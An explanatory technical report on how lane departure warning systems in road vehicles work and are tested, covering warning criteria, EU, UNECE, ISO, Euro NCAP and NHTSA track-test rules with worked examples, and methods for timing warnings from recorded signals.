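# Lane departure warning in road vehicles: how its safety is tested and what machine-learned event detection can contribute

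## What a lane departure warning does and when it should sound

Lane departure warning (LDW) is a driver-assistance function in cars, vans, trucks and buses. It alerts the driver by sound, light or vibration when the vehicle is unintentionally leaving its lane or about to do so. It does not steer or brake. Finding out whether LDW works and improves safety takes track tests, close study of recordings, long trials with ordinary drivers, and crash statistics. Machine-learned software can help with the recordings, because there are soon too many hours of them for people to review by hand.

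Lane departure warning addresses crashes in which a vehicle runs off the road. Pomerleau, Jochem and colleagues (1999) drew up design guidelines for such systems in *Run-Off-Road Collision Avoidance Using IVHS Countermeasures*, with funding from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In the 1992 US data they used, these crashes accounted for over 20% of police-reported crashes and over 41% of deaths inside vehicles. Their analysis of 200 crash reports gave driver incapacitation (typically drowsiness or drink) as the main cause in 20.1% of cases and inattention in 12.7%. A warning can plausibly help in those cases, but it can do little about excessive speed (32.0%) or a car that slides on a wet or icy road (16.0%). Even a flawless warning would therefore have been relevant to only about a third of these crashes, at least in the US of the early 1990s.

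### Three functions that respond to the same drift

A car is travelling at 90 km/h on a straight rural road. It is 1.8 m wide and centred in a 3.6 m lane, which leaves 0.9 m on each side. The driver looks down at a phone, and the car begins to drift towards the right-hand edge at 0.5 m/s. If the driver doesn't correct the steering, the right-hand tyres will reach the edge line in 1.8 s.

LDW only warns the driver, with a buzz or a shake of the steering wheel, and the driver has to steer back. Lane keeping assist (LKA) turns the car back towards its lane by steering or by braking individual wheels. Emergency lane keeping (ELK) makes similar corrections in critical cases, such as when the car is drifting towards a road edge or an oncoming or overtaking vehicle, and it is on by default at the start of every journey. These definitions follow Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions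 Protocol* (2026), which sets test rules for Europe's consumer car safety ratings.

In practice the three overlap. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) combines a warning and a steering or braking correction in one compulsory "emergency lane-keeping system" for cars and vans. The correction has to work only at solid lines. At dashed lines the regulation requires only a warning, because drivers may legally cross them and current technology has trouble telling whether a driver means to. A corrective intervention also counts as a haptic warning (one the driver feels), so a single tug on the wheel can be both the correction and the alert. This matters to anyone searching steering signals for warnings.

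*Regulation No 130* (2014), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), allows buses and trucks to use systems that only warn the driver and do not correct the vehicle's course. The United Nations (2025) has since circulated a draft regulation on emergency lane keeping for cars and vans.

### From the camera to the driver

Pomerleau and colleagues divide the system into sensing, a warning algorithm and a driver interface. Sensing typically uses a camera behind the windscreen and software that searches its images for lane markings. The guidelines describe this as almost certainly the most challenging part of the design. Markings are hard to detect when snow covers them or wet tarmac reflects street lights at night, and they stop at junctions. Under the guidelines, the system should bridge short gaps by extrapolating from its last good estimates for at least 15 m of travel or half a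 second, whichever is less. After an interruption, it should track the lane accurately again within 5 s.

Next the software estimates where the car is. What matters is the gap between the outer edge of the tyre and the edge of the lane. If the car's centre lies a distance p from the middle of the lane, towards the side in question, the gap d is:

d = (lane width − vehicle width) / 2 − p

In the example, a car 0.5 m to the right of centre has a remaining gap of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 m. Under the guidelines, the system should measure lateral position to within 10 cm, partly because drivers often misjudge the edge of their car by that much. The system can calculate lateral speed, the rate at which the gap shrinks, by comparing successive positions.

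The system then applies a criterion to these numbers to determine whether a departure is near. Even when it is, other conditions can suppress the alert. One is an active indicator, since a driver who signals presumably means to change lane. Another is low speed. The European Commission requires the warning to be active between 65 and 130 km/h, and UNECE requires it above 60 km/h, so a manufacturer may leave the function silent in town. Pomerleau and colleagues list further signs of the driver's intent, including braking, a sudden large steering input (perhaps a swerve round an obstacle) and a digital map that shows an exit ramp.

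A system that too seldom recognises a lane departure as intentional gives needless warnings, but if it assumes intent too readily, it fails to warn the drowsy drivers it is meant to help. The Commission therefore requires manufacturers to document which signals they use to suppress warnings and, where possible, the limit values. The technical service that assesses the vehicle must be satisfied that an unintentional drift within the range of the lane-keeping tests will not suppress the warning.

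A system may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to the driver's intent. *Lane Departure Warning System Research and Test Development*, by Barickman, Smith and Jones, describes NHTSA's tests of two camera systems, one factory-fitted and one aftermarket. The aftermarket system suppressed warnings for 5 s after each alert. It also stopped warning when it had found no lane lines for some time, and resumed only after it had detected good lines for a while. The approach to one test curve had no lines, so warnings stayed off through the curve even though the sensor was still outputting the car's lateral position. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R130* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the bus and truck rules, would also switch the warning off whenever an automated driving feature is active.

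Under both the EU and the UNECE rules, a lane departure warning can alert the driver with any two of light, sound and vibration. It can also use sound or vibration alone if the signal indicates the side towards which the vehicle is drifting.

### Distance to the edge, or time to the edge

Designers usually use one of two criteria to judge that a departure is near. The simpler one is distance to lane edge (DTLE), the lateral distance between the outer edge of the tyre and the edge of the lane, which turns negative once the tyre is across. The alert sounds when DTLE falls below a fixed value. If that value is zero, the result is what Pomerleau and colleagues call "electronic rumble strips". They say that this criterion needs only one quantity, which is fairly easy to measure, that small errors in that quantity cause only small errors in timing, and that drivers soon learn where the alert will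 come. But it ignores how fast the car is approaching the line.

Time to line crossing does. It is the distance to the lane edge divided by the lateral speed towards it. With 0.4 m left and a lateral speed of 0.5 m/s, the time to line crossing is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 s. Pomerleau and colleagues put the usual threshold at around 1 s, so in the phone example the alert would already have come, at 0.5 m from the edge. The two criteria part company as the drift gets slower or faster:

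| Lateral speed | Time to line crossing with 0.4 m left | DTLE when a 1 s threshold triggers | Time left when a 0.2 m threshold triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 4.0 s | 0.1 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.8 s | 0.5 m | 0.4 s |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.8 m | 0.25 s |

A warning that sounds at a fixed distance from the line gives the least time to the driver who is leaving the lane fastest. Sounding it at a fixed time before the vehicle would cross the line corrects this. It also means the warning does not sound for a driver who is close to the line but travelling almost parallel to it.

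The price is sensitivity to error. Software that derives lateral speed from changes in position amplifies any error in position. If it estimates 0.4 m/s when the true figure is 0.5, the 0.8 s in the example becomes 1.0 s, and the alert comes late. The simple division also assumes that lateral speed stays constant, whereas a car with its steering wheel held slightly turned follows an arc and approaches the line faster and faster. A more elaborate version adds lateral acceleration a to the lateral speed v:

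time = (−v + √(v² + 2ad)) / a

Including an acceleration of 0.3 m/s² reduces the estimated time left for the car in the example from 0.8 s to 0.67 s. But calculating acceleration requires a second round of differencing, which compounds the position errors again. Smoothing over a second or two of data steadies the estimate but makes it out of date. Pomerleau and colleagues doubted that this version could be used effectively. They saw more promise in one that uses additional sensors for the car's forward speed, heading and the curvature of the road ahead.

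Test protocols and standards place the lane edge at different points on the marking. Euro NCAP measures DTLE from the inner side. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2017), the international standard for lane departure warning, places the lane boundary at the centre. UNECE's track test measures from the outside edge. On a line 15 cm wide, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s takes 0.3 s to get from the inner side to the outer one, so two laboratories could time the same alert perfectly and still disagree about whether it came before the crossing.

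### What an earlier alert buys and what it costs

Suppose the driver with the phone needs a full second to look up and start steering. If the alert comes with 0.4 m left, the car drifts 0.5 m in that second and is 0.1 m over the edge before the driver begins to correct. With a threshold of 1.5 s, the alert comes at 0.75 m, and 0.25 m remains when the driver starts to steer. However, this alert sounds when the car is only 0.15 m from the centre of the lane, a position most drivers would call the middle. A 2 s threshold would be unworkable because a car drifting at 0.5 m/s would set off the alert even at the exact centre.

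Serious departures are also very rare. According to Pomerleau and colleagues' figures, a road departure crash happens about once in 84 years of driving a passenger vehicle, so almost every alert concerns a drift that would have ended harmlessly. They distinguish false alarms, in which the system misinterprets its sensor data, from nuisance alarms, in which it reads the situation correctly but the driver faces no real threat. A better camera reduces false alarms but not the nuisance alarms caused by a threshold that many drivers find too cautious. Measuring from a virtual boundary slightly outside the real one reduces unwanted alerts but leaves the driver less time to react.

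Evidence is mixed on whether drivers accept earlier alerts. *Influence of lane departure warnings onset and reliability on car drivers' behaviors* (Navarro, Deniel and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1996 track experiment in which an earlier alert produced more warnings, fewer departures and lower acceptance. In the paper's own simulator study, drivers trusted the earlier alert more and recovered more effectively with it. The 36 participants drove at 90 km/h and, at intervals, read words aloud from a screen mounted low and to one side. During half of these reading tasks, the simulator turned the car's heading by 1° so that it left the lane. The alert came either when the front tyre touched the inside edge of the marking or only when the tyre was wholly beyond the outside edge.

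The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the simulator, every planned warning accompanied a real crossing, and the only errors the researchers introduced were missing warnings. Even the "early" alert came when the tyre was at the line, so drivers had little chance to be annoyed by an alert about a drift they were already correcting. In a previous study by the same group, which did include false warnings, drivers accepted the later alert more readily, as they did on the track. The track result, though old, is probably the better guide to annoyance.

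Annoying warnings can reduce safety because drivers can turn the function off. Navarro and colleagues cite a survey in which only 59% of drivers said they kept it on. The European Commission had the same concern when it decided not to require steering correction at dashed lines, since unnecessary interventions might prompt drivers to switch the system off and lose its benefit altogether. ISO lets manufacturers set the warning threshold anywhere between an earliest and a latest warning line, and the latest line may lie outside the lane.

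### Warnings and departures

A warning event is the interval in which the vehicle issues a lane departure warning. A departure occurs when the outer edge of the tyre crosses the lane boundary, whether or not a warning sounded. A warning event can also occur without a departure.

If a driver distracted by a phone hears the alert and steers back in time, there is a warning but no departure, as intended. If a driver signals and changes lane, there is a departure but no warning, which is also correct. If snow covers the edge line and the car runs onto the verge without alerting the driver, there is again a departure but no warning, but this time the driver needed one. When both events occur, the departure can come first. In NHTSA tests on straight sections, a 2014 Van Hool coach gave its alerts after crossing the line, though no more than 0.2 m past it. A log of warnings therefore cannot replace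 a list of departures, because it omits every departure without a warning, and those are the cases an evaluator most needs to find.

Much of the evidence comes from the vehicle bus, often a controller area network (CAN) bus, which is the internal network a vehicle's control units use to exchange signals such as speed, steering angle and, in some vehicles, warning status. An event detector is software that marks whether and when an event, such as a warning or a departure, occurred in recorded signals. It runs after the drive and does not affect the alert the driver received. The car's lane-finding software may itself be machine-learned, but it is a separate program, and its errors have different consequences.

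Scoring a detector requires ground truth, a record of what really happened. Barickman and colleagues describe a simple way to record departures. On public roads, the experimenter left the lane on purpose and pressed a button each time. Precision is the share of detections that are real events, and recall is the share of real events that the detector finds. If a car issued 100 warnings and a detector marks 90 events, of which 81 are real warnings, the detector's precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%.

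The 19 warnings the detector missed look like failures by the car, although the detector was at fault. The 9 false detections can do more harm, because if one coincides with a departure for which the car gave no warning, the record shows a warning and hides the car's failure.

Such figures can eventually become part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The EU's rules require something similar in their safety audit, where the manufacturer must document that the lane-keeping system creates no safety-critical risks, whether it is working normally or has a fault.

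## Running the track test and deciding whether the warning passes

A track test reproduces the drift of an inattentive driver under controlled conditions and measures where the tyre is when the warning comes. Euro NCAP describes the procedure in detail in version 1.2 of its lane departure protocol (July 2026). The protocol mainly covers emergency lane keeping, but a test of the warning needs the same track, instruments and steady drift.

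### From the painted line to the verdict

The test lane is 3.5 to 3.7 m wide between the inner edges of its markings, on dry, even paving. The lines are solid or dashed and 10 to 25 cm wide. For tests in which the car drifts off the road, the paving gives way to grass or gravel, and the inner edge of any edge line is 20 to 30 cm from where the paving ends. The laboratory may not test in rain, in strong wind or in less than 2,000 lux of daylight, and the car may not drive towards or away from direct sun. Cracks, manhole covers and reflective studs must be at least 3 m from the middle of the lane. Because these conditions leave little to interfere with the camera, a missed warning is hard to attribute to the road.

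If the driver can adjust the timing of the warning, the laboratory tests the middle setting and then the next poorer one. It turns off lane centring, which would keep the car from drifting. The manufacturer may ask for up to 100 km of ordinary driving beforehand to calibrate the sensors.

The car then accelerates to the test speed, which it must hold to within 1 km/h, and drives straight for 2 s. A steering robot, which is a motor that turns the steering wheel, can now guide it along a gentle arc until it points slightly towards the line. The angle sets the lateral speed:

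lateral speed = forward speed × sin(heading angle)

The US test in NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) uses a forward speed of 72.4 km/h (20.1 m/s) and an arc with a radius of 1,200 m. To drift at 0.5 m/s, the car has to point 1.4° away from the direction of the lane. It turns through that angle in about 30 m, or 1.5 s, and moves 0.37 m sideways. A 1.8 m wide car that started in the middle of a 3.6 m lane would then be 0.53 m from the lane line. If its system responded at 0.6 m, it would respond before the drift reached 0.5 m/s.

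One remedy is to start the run further from the line. Euro NCAP has another for systems that intervene early, in which the car drives straight towards a curved marking and meets it at the same angle as in the ordinary test, so it doesn't need to turn first. In either layout, the lateral speed must stay within 0.05 m/s of the target.

Where the system may also steer, the laboratory makes the robot release the wheel at least 5 m before the point of intervention, because a robot still holding the car to its path would resist the correction and could hide it. If the manufacturer has not supplied that point, the laboratory drives the path twice, with the system off and then on, and looks for where the steering torque, the speed or the yaw rate (how fast the car is turning about its vertical axis) begins to differ. After the release, the wheel is free or a driver's hands rest on it without deliberate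 force.

Instruments record the run at least 100 times a second and must measure lateral position to within 3 cm and heading to within 0.1°. Both measurements are needed to locate the tyres, because the position sensor is elsewhere on the car. If the sensor sits 2 m behind the front axle, a heading of 1.4° towards the line puts the front tyre 5 cm closer to it than if the car were parallel to the line. The laboratory therefore measures where the outer edge of each tyre meets the road and combines those dimensions with the car's position and heading. At the US test speed, a heading error of 0.1° would change a lateral speed calculated from heading by 0.035 m/s, or 7% of a 0.5 m/s drift.

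The laboratory also needs to know when the warning started, and finding that time in the recorded signals is a separate task. A run that tests the warning ends when the warning starts. A run that tests steering continues for 2 s after the car begins to turn back or the system fails to hold it. To decide whether the warning passes, the laboratory compares the tyre's position when the warning started with the permitted limits.

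### The legal minimum and the international standard

In the EU, new cars and vans must have emergency lane keeping, while new buses and trucks must have a lane departure warning. UN Regulation 130 contains the test for that warning in buses and goods vehicles over 3.5 tonnes. UN Regulation 178 covers emergency lane keeping in cars and vans. Euro NCAP's separate truck ratings build on the legal requirement by giving credit to trucks that steer back into the lane as well as warning the driver.

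UNECE Regulation 130, as published in 2014, requires only four runs on the track. The tester drives at 65 ± 3 km/h and lets the vehicle drift gently over the marking at between 0.1 and 0.8 m/s, using two different rates on each side. The warning must come by the time the outside of the front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m beyond the outer edge of the marking. If the driver can adjust the warning threshold, the tester chooses the setting that allows the largest departure.

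The regulation requires more than the track test checks. The system has to warn on straight roads and in curves whose inner marking has a radius of 250 m or more, but the departure test does not have to include a curve. The tester uses one country's markings, in good condition, and the manufacturer uses documents to show that the system can handle the other markings on a long list, as well as different vehicle loads. The regulation also allows the system to suppress the warning when a driver's action indicates an intention to leave the lane, but it does not specify which actions count.

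Two further checks cover a system that has failed or been switched off. The tester disconnects a component and confirms that a yellow light comes on, and that it comes on again after the ignition is switched off and on. If the vehicle has an off switch for the warning, the tester confirms that the warning function is back at the next start. These checks are useful because a driver who expects a warning may be worse off with a system that isn't working than with no system.

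ISO covers cars as well as trucks and buses, on highways and similar roads. It divides systems into two classes:

| Class | Curve radius | Must operate from |
|---|---|---|
| I | 500 m or more | 20 m/s (72 km/h) |
| II | 250 m or more | 17 m/s (61 km/h) |

The latest permitted warning comes 0.3 m beyond the lane boundary for cars and 1 m beyond it for trucks and buses. Unlike the UN regulation, the standard also limits how early a warning may come. For slow drifts, the earliest point is 0.75 m before the boundary. For drifts between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s, it is the distance the vehicle drifts in 1.5 s, and for faster drifts it stays at 1.5 m. A 1.8 m wide car drifting at 0.6 m/s may therefore warn 0.9 m before the boundary, when it is still in the middle of a 3.6 m lane.

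The ISO standard includes tests for false alarms and for repeatability, which requires a set share of the warnings to fall within a given range. Like the UN regulation, it lets the driver suppress a warning, and it also lets a system feature do so after detecting that a departure is intended. It does not cover roadworks or other places with temporary or irregular markings.

Regulation 130 sets no limit on how early the warning may sound, which is a weakness. A system that sounded every time a truck moved slightly off centre would pass all four drifts, but a driver would probably soon switch it off.

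### European ratings: half a point for a warning

The warning plays only a small part in Euro NCAP's current ratings. The main test checks whether emergency lane keeping stops the car from leaving the road. It covers a grid of forward speeds from 50 to 100 km/h and lateral speeds from 0.2 to 0.7 m/s, divided into a standard range and a more demanding extended range. The warning earns credit only in the extended range and where the steering correction fails, and it then earns half the credit the correction would have earned.

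The driver must also be able to feel the warning. A steering-wheel vibration or a noticeable tug qualifies if it clearly relates to the car's sideways movement, but a buzzer alone does not. The warning must come before the distance to lane edge (DTLE) reaches −0.1 m, at lateral speeds up to at least 0.7 m/s. In the road-edge test, DTLE is measured to the end of the paving, so part of the front wheel may already be on the grass when the warning comes.

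Road-edge departures are worth 5 points, of which the extended range contributes 0.5. A car that relied on its warning throughout that range would get half of this, or 0.25 points, so for cars the rating now depends very little on the quality of the warning itself.

The laboratory drives only five of the combinations in the grid. Before testing begins, the manufacturer submits a pass or fail prediction for every combination, which it can base on simulation or simply assert without further evidence. Euro NCAP then picks three combinations at random from the standard range and two from the extended range, leaving out those where the manufacturer expects no performance.

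In the extended range, the penalty for a wrong prediction depends on whether simulation supports it. A manufacturer that passes one of the two extended runs keeps half the score for that range if its prediction was based on simulation, and none if it was only a claim. In the standard range, passing two of the three runs keeps 67% of the score in either case. These penalties give manufacturers a reason to be careful, but five runs are too few to catch wrong predictions reliably. If a fifth of the claimed passes in the standard range were wrong, three random runs would miss all of them about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

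The routine check excludes road-edge runs above 80 km/h because they put people and equipment at risk. Manufacturers that claim a pass at these speeds have to supply simulations or their own track data for a random selection of cases. Euro NCAP keeps the right to test any of them itself.

The protocol groups rain, fog, dirt, low sun and unusual lane boundaries under robustness. The manufacturer has to show, using field data from real driving, that the function remains available in these conditions or that perception does not become significantly worse. Euro NCAP may also request a test in darkness, and it can check lane markings of other types, colours and widths during a drive on the road. The field data and extra checks add conditions that a dry daytime track cannot offer. But a record that the function was available in rain does not establish that it warned at every departure in rain,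 and the manufacturer collects the field data while having the most to gain from a good result.

Cars with a Driver State Link, which connects lane support to the system that monitors the driver, earn a further 3 points, twelve times the most that a warning can add. When the driver is attentive and unimpaired, and is steering or otherwise acting as though the departure is deliberate, the car must withhold its correction or make it much easier to override. It must return to full sensitivity immediately if the driver becomes distracted or drowsy, and in less than a second if it can no longer determine the driver's state. It must stay at full sensitivity near a road edge, or with oncoming or overtaking traffic alongside, whatever the driver is doing.

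Linking lane support's sensitivity to the driver's state is meant to make the system tolerable enough for people to leave it on. Euro NCAP has also begun to score how smoothly and intuitively such systems work in everyday driving, in response to consumers' concerns about intrusive or unpredictable interventions. Single-vehicle track tests take place with the driver's state unknown, and so at full sensitivity. A car that tugs at the wheel in every test run may therefore not do so in a similar drift on the road, if the system classifies the driver as attentive and the line crossing as intentional.

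### The US test and one verdict in numbers

The US government's New Car Assessment Program, which is separate from Euro NCAP, has assessed LDW since the 2011 model year and awards a tick to models that pass. The older test assessed the warning alone. For example, NHTSA reported that a 2013 Ford Fusion, which warns by vibrating the steering wheel, passed on three types of lane marking, with departures to both sides.

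The December 2024 decision added lane keeping assist and made the warning part of the same test. NHTSA now specifies ten combinations of marking and direction. Six have a single line, which is solid white, dashed yellow or a row of raised markers known as Botts' dots. Four have lines on both sides, to check that a correction does not send the car out of the lane on the other side. The car drives each combination once at each of five lateral speeds, from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s, and must pass all 50 runs.

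To pass, the car must both warn the driver and correct its steering in time. A visual signal must appear when the car is no more than 0.75 m from the inner edge of the line and before it is more than 0.3 m past that edge. The steering correction, which serves as a second, haptic alert, must begin within the same limits and no earlier than the visual signal. The car may not go more than 0.3 m past the edge, and neither the warning nor the correction may occur while it is still in its lane and more than 0.75 m from the line.

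Suppose a car drifts to the right at a steady 0.5 m/s, towards a solid white line 15 cm wide. The outer edge of its tyre reaches the inner edge of the line 12.00 s into the recording, and the warning symbol lights up at 12.70 s. In those 0.70 s the tyre has travelled 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35 m, which is 5 cm past the 0.30 m limit. The run fails, and the car fails the test even if it passed the other 49 runs.

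The same timing would satisfy other rules, because they measure from other parts of the line and allow different distances beyond it:

| Rule | Latest point, from the inner edge | Time to reach it at 0.5 m/s | Warning at 0.35 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, cars | 0.30 m | 0.60 s | Too late |
| ISO, cars | 0.375 m | 0.75 s | In time |
| UNECE, trucks and buses | 0.45 m | 0.90 s | In time |
| ISO, trucks and buses | 1.075 m | 2.15 s | In time |

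Under the European rating, whether a haptic warning passes would depend on where the paving ends and the grass begins. The protocol allows distances of both 0.20 m and 0.30 m from the inner edge of the line. At 0.20 m, the tyre would be 0.15 m over the road edge and the warning would be too late. At 0.30 m, the tyre would be only 0.05 m over and the warning would count.

Small measurement errors can also reverse the result. If the symbol had come on at 12.60 s and the laboratory had recorded it 0.1 s late, the true distance would be 0.30 m, right at the limit. At 0.6 m/s, a car that warns at ISO's earliest point would fail the US test for warning too soon, because it would still be 0.825 m from the inner edge of this line.

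NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) moved the start of the new tests from model year 2026 to 2027. An industry association had asked for the delay, citing unresolved technical questions and the time needed to redesign vehicles and buy test equipment. NHTSA also wanted to finish trying out the new procedures on 2025 models. For 2026 models, it kept the separate tick for LDW and offered early credit to any model whose manufacturer declared that it passed the new tests. A model that passed the LKA test also received the LDW tick.

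The new programme has begun. In September 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* included lane keeping assist among the features covered by the safety information for 2027 models, but did not list LDW separately. A graded rating for crash avoidance would show how well a car performs, not only whether it passes. The 2024 plan had this rating starting in late 2027, but a proposal from August 2026 would delay it by a year, according to PRIA's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026), a summary of the official notice.

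### What two series of tests found

In track tests of four cars in 2021, the warning came on average 1.33 ft (0.41 m) before the line and 0.76 s before the crossing, at a lateral speed of 1.45 ft/s (0.44 m/s). That average is well inside the US limits, but individual runs may have fallen outside them.

The three averages can all be correct even though dividing 1.33 ft by 1.45 ft/s gives 0.92 s, not 0.76 s. Averaging the times from each run generally gives a different result from dividing the average distance by the average speed. For example, if one run has 0.5 ft left at 1 ft/s and another has 2 ft left at 2 ft/s, the times are 0.5 s and 1 s, which average 0.75 s. Dividing the average distance of 1.25 ft by the average speed of 1.5 ft/s gives 0.83 s.

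The size and direction of the gap carry some information. If each run has a constant lateral speed, then:

average distance = average time × average speed + covariance of time and speed

The covariance is positive when faster runs tend to have more time left, and here it would have to be 1.33 − 0.76 × 1.45 = 0.23 ft. If the system warned at a fixed time before the line, the covariance would be zero, and dividing the averages would give the correct average time, 0.92 s. If it warned at a fixed distance, faster runs would have less time left, and the average time would be above 0.92 s. Neither criterion alone can therefore produce an average of 0.76 s.

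The cars that warned earlier may also have drifted faster. Or the drift may have sped up after the warning, so that the tyre reached the line sooner than its speed at the warning would imply. A lateral acceleration of about 0.24 m/s² would explain the whole difference. The averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right, but 0.76 s is the figure to use, because 0.92 s overstates the time drivers had by a fifth.

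In NHTSA's tests, the 2014 Van Hool coach did give alerts on straight sections, though slightly after the line, as already described. The more serious problem was in right-hand curves, where NHTSA recorded no warning in 3 of 20 runs. That is a miss rate of 15%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 3% to 38%.

Four drifts under Regulation 130 might not reveal such a fault, because none of them has to be on a curve. Even if all four were on a curve, a system that missed 15% of departures would pass all of them 52% of the time (0.85⁴). If all runs were repeats of a single test, 50 passes would rule out a miss rate above about 6% with 95% confidence, while four would rule out only rates above 53%. But the US test varies the conditions between runs, so a fault confined to one marking and direction would have just five chances to appear.

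### Beyond a clean, dry track

All the US runs are driven at 72.4 km/h along straight lines. The 2024 plan adds higher speeds, curves and unmarked road edges later, starting in late 2030. The European grid includes road edges and speeds up to 100 km/h, but its routine checks stop at 80 km/h. None of these laboratories would ordinarily test a worn line on a wet motorway at night at 120 km/h.

A track test also includes very little ordinary driving. Each run lasts seconds and almost always contains a planned departure, so it can show whether the warning comes when it should, but it gives hardly any information about how often false alarms occur. The upper distance limit in the US test and ISO's false alarm test catch a badly set threshold, but they do not cover the seams, tyre tracks and old roadwork lines that a camera may mistake for a lane marking over thousands of kilometres.

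Testers pay even less attention to suppression, in which the system withholds a warning because it judges that the driver means to change lane. The warning sounds in the test because the robot keeps the indicator off and the wheel still, so the system detects no such intent. A drowsy driver may make small, clumsy steering movements that a system mistakes for intent, but the warning runs do not reproduce those movements and so cannot show whether this happens. The runs also leave out a driver who has to hear the alert, understand it and steer, so even a perfect score does not establish the warning's effect on crashes.

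Judging how much these omissions matter requires comparing the test with real departures, but crash records often lack the necessary detail. *Field Relevance of the New Car Assessment Program Lane Departure Warning* compared the older US test with 890 road-departure crashes. The database did not record how each vehicle had left its lane or what markings were there, so the researchers gathered this information from scene diagrams and photographs.

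## Establishing from recordings when the warning was given

The result of a track test depends on when the warning started. Euro NCAP defines a variable for this time but does not include it in its list of required accuracies, which covers measurements such as position, heading and steering-wheel velocity.

### Request, vibration, perception

A warning that shakes the steering wheel starts in stages. When the car reaches the warning threshold, the software sends a request over the vehicle bus, and a motor in the wheel then begins to vibrate. The driver can feel the vibration only when it is strong enough to stand out from ordinary road vibration. Sounds and lights follow the same sequence, with a loudspeaker or a lamp in place of the motor.

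The delay between request and vibration can be long enough to change a result. Lenkeit and Kebschull (2013), in *Final Report of Lane Departure Warning Testing of a 2013 Ford Fusion*, logged the distance to the line twice in each run: when the request appeared on the bus, and when an accelerometer detected the vibration. Averaged over the 42 valid runs, the tyre moved 7 cm sideways between the two. The test rules capped lateral speed at 0.6 m/s at the time of the alert, so the average delay was at least 0.12 s. (One run has the same distance in both columns. This is probably a slip in the log, since the gap is at least 4.6 cm in all the others.)

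In 13 of the 42 runs, the tyre was still inside the line when the warning request appeared on the bus, but over the line's inner edge by the time the steering wheel vibrated. This delay did not change any result under the US limit of 30 cm. Under a limit of 10 cm, the figure Euro NCAP uses for road edges, 14 of the 42 runs would have passed if the warning was timed from the bus request but failed if it was timed from the vibration. In the most extreme case, the request came at 10 cm and the vibration at 23 cm.

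The same caution applies to the four cars tested in 2021, which warned on average 0.76 s before the crossing. In *Testing and Analysis of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist*, Nguyen, Famiglietti and colleagues (2021) collected the cars' control inputs from the data bus. If they also took the warning times from the bus, drivers had on average somewhat less than 0.76 s of warning.

A bus message requesting vibration does not prove that the driver felt it. If the motor is broken, or the control unit that drives it has a software fault, the message may go out as usual while the wheel stays still. The Fusion's driver can also set the vibration to high, normal or low, and might not notice the low setting when wearing gloves on a rough road. The test used the high setting.

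Euro NCAP gives credit for a haptic warning only if the driver can notice it, so an outside tester needs evidence from the steering wheel itself. An external sensor also works in much the same way on every car, and the tester doesn't need an explanation from the manufacturer.

### Asking the driver

The simplest way to establish when the warning was given is to ask the test driver. In *A Machine Learning-based Algorithm for Automated Detection of Frequency-based Events*, Medghalchi and Vogel (2023) write that test drivers usually report on a questionnaire when the steering wheel vibrated. They object that such reports are subjective and prone to error, and that drivers may give the answer they think others want.

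Reaction time is a more basic problem. In *Heavy-Vehicle Lane Departure Warning Test Development*, Hoover, Rao and colleagues (2014) fitted two warning systems to one truck and had the driver switch on the indicator as soon as a warning sounded, to see whether this would cut the warning short. In the five runs to the left, only one system sounded, and the driver took between 0.49 and 0.58 s to operate the indicator. This driver was expecting the warning and had nothing else to react to.

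At 0.7 m/s, a car drifts 35 cm in half a second. A driver with a thumb already on a button would react faster, but the car drifts 10 cm in only 0.14 s. Subtracting a typical reaction time would remove most of the delay but not its variation. Even the 0.09 s spread in those five runs amounts to 6 cm at that speed.

The driver's report is still useful for establishing whether the vibration was noticeable, which no sensor measures directly. It just shouldn't supply the time.

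### Sensors in the cabin

Few sensors can time an audible warning better than a microphone. Lenkeit and Kebschull's equipment digitised sound 10,000 times a second, and sound takes only about 3 ms to travel a metre. They detected visual warnings with a light sensor that responded in under 10 ms. They recorded the light sensor and the accelerometer 100 times a second, which can add a further delay of up to 10 ms. Any laboratory can buy and fit these sensors without help from the carmaker.

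That independence was useful in the truck tests because only one of the two systems had a bus output. Hoover and colleagues therefore also recorded the sound through separate left and right microphones and filmed the system's display and the dashboard lamps. Video gives less precise timing, since at 30 frames a second it can time a lamp lighting up only to within 33 ms.

Both systems' warnings lasted at most a second, even when the driver kept the truck on the line. The recording therefore contains one short burst to find, and the end of the burst does not mark the truck's return to its lane.

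Vibration warnings are harder to time than tones because the steering wheel also moves for other reasons. An accelerometer on the wheel measures its shaking, and a torque sensor on the steering column measures twisting force, including the force used to steer. Laboratories that use a steering robot can already record torque with their existing equipment. Medghalchi and Vogel found the warning hard to pick out by eye in the torque recordings because of background vibration.

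The same warnings were clearly visible in the car's own steering-angle signal, which was read from the bus and used as ground truth. That signal measures the wheel's movement, so it is better evidence of a vibration than a message requesting one would be, even though both travel over the same network.

Routine filtering can also remove the warning from a recording. Euro NCAP has laboratories filter acceleration and steering-wheel velocity and force to remove frequencies above 10 Hz. The Fusion's steering wheel vibrates at about 19 Hz to warn the driver, and a filter of the specified type would reduce the amplitude of that vibration to roughly 1/2,200 of its original value. Anyone looking for such a warning needs the raw data, which the protocol also requires the laboratory to supply.

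### From a shaking wheel to a start time

Lenkeit and Kebschull used a conventional method to find the start of a warning:

1. Before the test runs, they recorded the warning and calculated how much power it had at each frequency, to find the one that dominated.
2. They set a band-pass filter around that frequency, which keeps a narrow range and suppresses everything else. For vibrations the range was 20% either side, or 15.2 to 22.8 Hz in the Fusion's case. For sounds it was 5%.
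3. They ran the filter over the recording forwards and then backwards. A filter normally delays the signal, and the backward pass cancels the delay.
4. They rectified the result, which turns the negative half of each wave positive, and compared it with a threshold. The warning starts when the signal first exceeds the threshold.

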